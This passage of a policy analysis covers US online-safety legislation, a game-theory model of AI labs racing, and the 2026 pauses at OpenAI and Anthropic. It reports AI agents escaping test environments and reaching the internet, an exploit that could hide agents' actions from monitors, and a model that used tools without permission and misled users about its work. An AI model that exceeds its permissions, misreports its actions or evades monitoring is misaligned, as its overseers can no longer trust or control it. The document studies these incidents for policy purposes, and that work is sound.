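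Blumenthal, who chaired that subcommittee, and Marsha Blackburn, its senior Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would require social media platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from certain harms. Haugen's influence on this bill is unusually clear, since its two sponsors had questioned her four months earlier. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 by 91 to 3, but the House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Some critics thought it would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. After its sponsors introduced it again, members also disagreed about whether it should override state laws.

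In the last week of September 2026, senators tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and at least one objected. Nearly five years had passed since Haugen testified. The 2026 elections can't explain most of that delay, and neither can a lack of evidence or public interest.

In the meantime, six new whistleblowers from Meta had given Congress information for a September 2025 hearing on children's safety, two of them in public. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reproduces a July 2026 letter in which Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had dismissed two of the others after they cooperated. He also complained that Meta had not fully answered questions he had sent fifteen months earlier. The allegation is unproven, but insiders can put themselves at risk by helping with a hearing even when it changes no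 law.

The Senate has acted much faster on some harms from AI. In January 2026 it unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which strengthens protection against AI-enabled sexual exploitation. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) connects the vote to the scandal over people using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent. The victims were identifiable, anyone could see the harm, and the bill addressed a narrow abuse that almost no senator wanted to defend. An unmonitored training run has none of these features until something goes wrong. A safety lead may therefore have more success asking for one narrow duty, such as reporting every escape from a test environment, than for a general law on frontier AI.

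Haugen had more effect outside Congress. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram in November 2021, and more than 40 states sued Meta two years later. She also gave evidence in October 2021 to a committee of the British Parliament examining a draft online safety law. The government had published the draft before she came forward, but members could still change the text when she gave evidence. Parliament passed the law in 2023.

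## What companies have done under competitive pressure

No federal law covers frontier safety, so American developers largely decide for themselves how much time to spend on safeguards, and each knows that a competitor may spend less. Executives cite this as a reason not to slow down alone. A simple game theory model shows why that reason is plausible and under what conditions it no longer holds.

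### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each have a new model and must choose whether to delay it for more safety work or press on. If both delay, each gets 3 points. If both press on, each gets 1, because neither gains on the other and both take more risk. If only one delays, it gets 0, while its rival wins its customers and gets 4.

Company A doesn't know what company B will do, but pressing on is one point better for A either way. If B delays, A gets 4 points by pressing on and 3 by delaying. If B presses on, A gets 1 by pressing on and 0 by delaying. B is in the same position, so both press on and get 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

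Now suppose a company loses 2 points if it presses on. A scandal might penalize one company this way, and a law might penalize both. In each pair of numbers below, A's payoff comes first.

| A's choice | B's choice | No penalty | Penalty on A only | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Delay | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Delay | Press on | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Press on | Delay | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
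| Press on | Press on | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If only A faces the penalty, A does better to delay whatever B does, but B still does better to press on. A ends up with 0 and B with 4, so the scandal has made A more careful and benefited B. If both face the penalty, both delay and get 3 each. Neither incurs the penalty, and both are better off than they were without the law. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a law that restricts it.

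A penalty deters companies only if, on average, it exceeds what they gain by pressing on. In this game that gain is one point, so a 2-point penalty imposed on only 40% of offenders, which averages 0.8 points, would change nothing. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any large developer it covers.

### What the game leaves out

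In the game, the companies choose once and at the same time, can't make a binding agreement, and care only about their own points. A safety failure carries no separate penalty.

Developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose there is always a 50% chance of another round, and that once either company presses on, both do so from then on. A company that keeps delaying can expect 3 points now and 3 later, or 6 in total. One that presses on gets 4 now and an expected 1 later, or 5 in total, so both have reason to keep delaying. But this incentive exists only if each company can see what the other is doing, and a training run is much easier to hide than a release. It also fails if one company might win permanently in the next round, because the loser could not respond.

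A safety failure can cost a company more than a delay would. Suppose pressing on carries a 10% chance of a failure that would cost the company 20 points in lawsuits and lost customers, but would cost a smaller rival only 5. The expected cost is 2 points for the company and 0.5 for the rival. If a delay would cost each of them more than 0.5 points but less than 2, the company delays even without a law, and the rival presses on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race to superintelligence, describes a similar outcome in which the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. With other payoffs, both players pause, both race, or both would rather pause but don't trust each other to.

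The risk of a catastrophe that hurts everyone may do less than one would expect to make a company delay a dangerous AI model. If the company thinks a rival will build the model anyway, it expects to suffer the disaster whether or not it delays, so the disaster gives it no reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a cancellation effect of this kind in a game-theoretic model where ruin harms both players equally.

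The risk may also build up too slowly for executives to notice. In a repeated game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies that both cut corners get 2.0 points each per round, compared with 1.0 if both are careful. The only penalty for cutting corners is a higher chance of a setback later, so an executive could see several good results before the first bad one.

### Anthropic's policy revision

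Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February is the 2026 event that best fits the game. The company dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the game, a company that promises to pause whatever its competitors do accepts 0 points if they continue.

The revision came months before the Hugging Face incident, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so none of them caused it. Competition is a better explanation. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that design their successors, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one developer would change who was ahead without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is close to the strategy that makes delay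 worthwhile in the repeated game. The essay appeared after the revision, so it is only indirect evidence of what executives were thinking in February.

In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, and withdrawing it publicly is more honest than secretly breaking it. GovAI also found that the revision lowered none of the existing safeguards. The argument against the revision is that a public promise acts as a self-imposed penalty, because breaking it would cause a scandal. Dropping the promise therefore made it easier for Anthropic to continue without pausing. Anthropic did not rule out pausing, and it paused some of its training later that year.

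### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. The company then checked each type of work before letting it resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning. The table lists the main decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

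| Decision | What stopped | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Yes; OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled this version but may train later models from its base |
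| Anthropic, summer | Some higher-risk training environments, for several weeks by the company's own account of 31 August | Probably, though it is unclear whether all of them have resumed |

The summer pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. In early September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited group. The model was one of those whose risks had prompted the slowdown.

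The new safeguards may set OpenAI back more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that its models' work takes about 20% more computing power when it is monitored. A competitor that skips monitoring can use that computing power for something else, and it keeps this advantage after a pause ends.

The September pause followed a configuration error that gave a research model limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and wrote that it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

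Outsiders had little chance to check this before training resumed. OpenAI restarted on 1 October, the day it dismissed the three safety researchers, and announced the restart on 23 October. No public evidence connects the restart to the dismissals. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

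The case of GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI had finished the model and planned to sell it. The company had designed it to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without permission, and it was more likely than earlier models to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. OpenAI confirmed its decision to halt the launch the day before its annual developer conference.

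### What caused the pauses

The incidents, pressure from staff and outside scrutiny could each have led the companies to pause. OpenAI attributes its summer slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, early evidence that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and rapid progress in its research. Companies have a reason to describe their decisions as responsible, so the timing is worth checking.

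OpenAI continued despite the two employees' e-mails about monitoring and the warning signs of May and June. It paused only after its agents had broken into another company. This suggests that staff warnings weren't enough on their own to make it pause. It is unclear whether the harm or the publicity did, because OpenAI learned on 20 July that it was responsible and told the public the next day.

The dates also rule out a few outside causes of the two-week pause. OpenAI's wording on 18 August suggests that the pause was already over. If so, it began by 4 August, before Greg Casar's first letter, Josh Hawley's inquiry and Coxon's resignation. By then, however, hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and two members of the House had asked for a briefing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company announced its changes while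 it and its competitors faced increased scrutiny.

The September pause gives a slightly better comparison. OpenAI did not stop its tests in May, when agents also got onto the internet. The September incident seems no worse, but OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, so something other than the incident must have changed. Executives may have learned from Hugging Face how such an escape could end, or feared how staff, Congress and the public would react to a second one. Sam Altman had also publicly endorsed a slower pace eight days earlier, so carrying on would have been embarrassing.

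The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of a company basing a decision on safety tests. Jain identified the tests the model had failed, and the company accepted a visible setback. The Federal Trade Commission did not confirm its investigation of AI companies until two days later, although OpenAI may have known about it sooner. But the decision also made commercial sense, because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence that the company would delay a dangerous model that customers liked.

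Anthropic's reasons for pausing some training environments are the least clear from the public record. Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, hundreds of its employees had signed the letter, and its main rival was in serious trouble over a similar failure. Any of these could explain the pause. Internal messages from the days when executives at either company decided to pause would help settle the question, and a congressional committee could subpoena them.

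### Dario Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) are that AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer and that the Hugging Face incident showed what a swarm of agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

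He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks that an extra year or two, spent on making AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
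3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. In the game, a scandal at one company would then count against both. But a company that only says it will act this way still gains by pressing on, unless it is penalized for breaking its word.

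The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body.

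Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If his account is accurate, Meta had already delayed a model, while Musk did not commit his company to anything in his reply.

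Anthropic has at least partly kept its promise on evaluators. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. OpenAI signed its agreements with four organisations in November.

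Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But the two firms already run a joint business group. In an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators argue that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should do this work.

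None of this shows that development has slowed. Amodei says explicitly in his essay that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and a company could host evaluators while improving its models as fast as before. Evaluators can report that a company has broken a promise, but they can't stop a training run. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. He adds in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

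### Chinese developers

The most common argument against slowing down alone is that Chinese developers would catch up. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. If AI comes to decide military power, even a brief Chinese lead might do lasting harm. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Donald Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

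Competitive pressure is worse because limits on AI development are hard to verify. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei compares a limit on AI's self-improvement to the arms control treaties that capped missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering routine questions. The article notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance.

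The argument from competition with China depends on how close China is and what a lead is worth. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Chinese developers are too far behind for pacing to cause American companies to lose their lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those advantages.

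If the American lead over China is one year, a six-week safety test would use up about 12% of it, which may be worthwhile to find out whether a model can escape. Nine such delays would use up the whole year if Chinese developers did not delay too. The argument about competition with China is therefore much stronger against a long national pause than against a head of safety's request for one more test. It is weakest against better containment, because an escaped model does not help the United States keep its lead.

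The claim that the winner takes everything can be self-fulfilling. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, whether an agreement is rational depends partly on the size of the winner's advantage. An American president who says the winner takes everything therefore gives China a reason to race too. Amodei wants to slow down while widening the American lead through tighter chip controls, which Chinese leaders could easily see as a request to accept defeat. China's state-run Global Times described his essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

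### Stock market listings

Training frontier models is very expensive, and a public listing is one way to raise the money. Investors who expect rapid growth may sell their shares if a company delays its models. The company would then find it harder to buy computing power and keep its researchers, including safety researchers. A careful developer that runs out of money also loses its influence over other developers.

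However, companies choose when to list. Karpf points out that Amodei, though very concerned about the dangers, was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's listing, which went ahead 68 days after the essay. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has more legal room than an ordinary company to put its public mission ahead of shareholders' profits.

Altman took the opposite course, at least in public, saying on the day of the essay that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to list in 2026, given the growing concerns about AI safety. But he may have given up very little, because a 2026 listing was already unlikely. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that a month earlier his chief financial officer had told staff that a listing could come as early as 2027.

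A stock market listing could make a company more careful, because shareholders can sue over misleading claims about safety and a serious incident could wipe out more value than a delayed release would. Such a company resembles the leader in the game, who has 20 points to lose. But investors can price in a missed release immediately, while they may never learn of a break-in that an extra month of testing prevented. On balance, a listing probably adds to the pressure to release, but Anthropic is not known to have hurried a particular model because of its own listing.

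### Antitrust law

Companies could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to delay together, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn some types outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks much like one of these, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or sell products.

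A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lost such a case could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials did not. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but company lawyers would still have good reason to advise against an agreement.

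The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others working on similar models stop until they meet a safety threshold. They describe four versions:

| Version | Antitrust risk, following Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
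| Developers agree with one another to pause | High |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Lower, but courts may still see a joint restraint |
| The law requires developers to pause | Largely none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make an agreement effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the best proof that it exists. David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Taken literally, his advice was to make the kind of agreement that carries the most legal risk.

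Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down on its own. OpenAI didn't need an exemption to pause its training or cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The day after the essay, Altman said that companies don't need to wait for an exemption before strengthening their safeguards. If a safety lead is told that antitrust law rules out a six-week test, they can reasonably ask which agreement with a competitor the test would involve.

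There are also good reasons to keep the law strict. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the proposed exemption "a cartel by any other name". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers. Felstead wants to make safety agreements easier, but he opposes a general exemption and favors a narrow one with conditions. A law that required pauses would avoid private deals between competitors, but it could still burden small companies. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as SB 53 exempts them from its strictest rules, but a small company might then catch up by skipping the safeguards.
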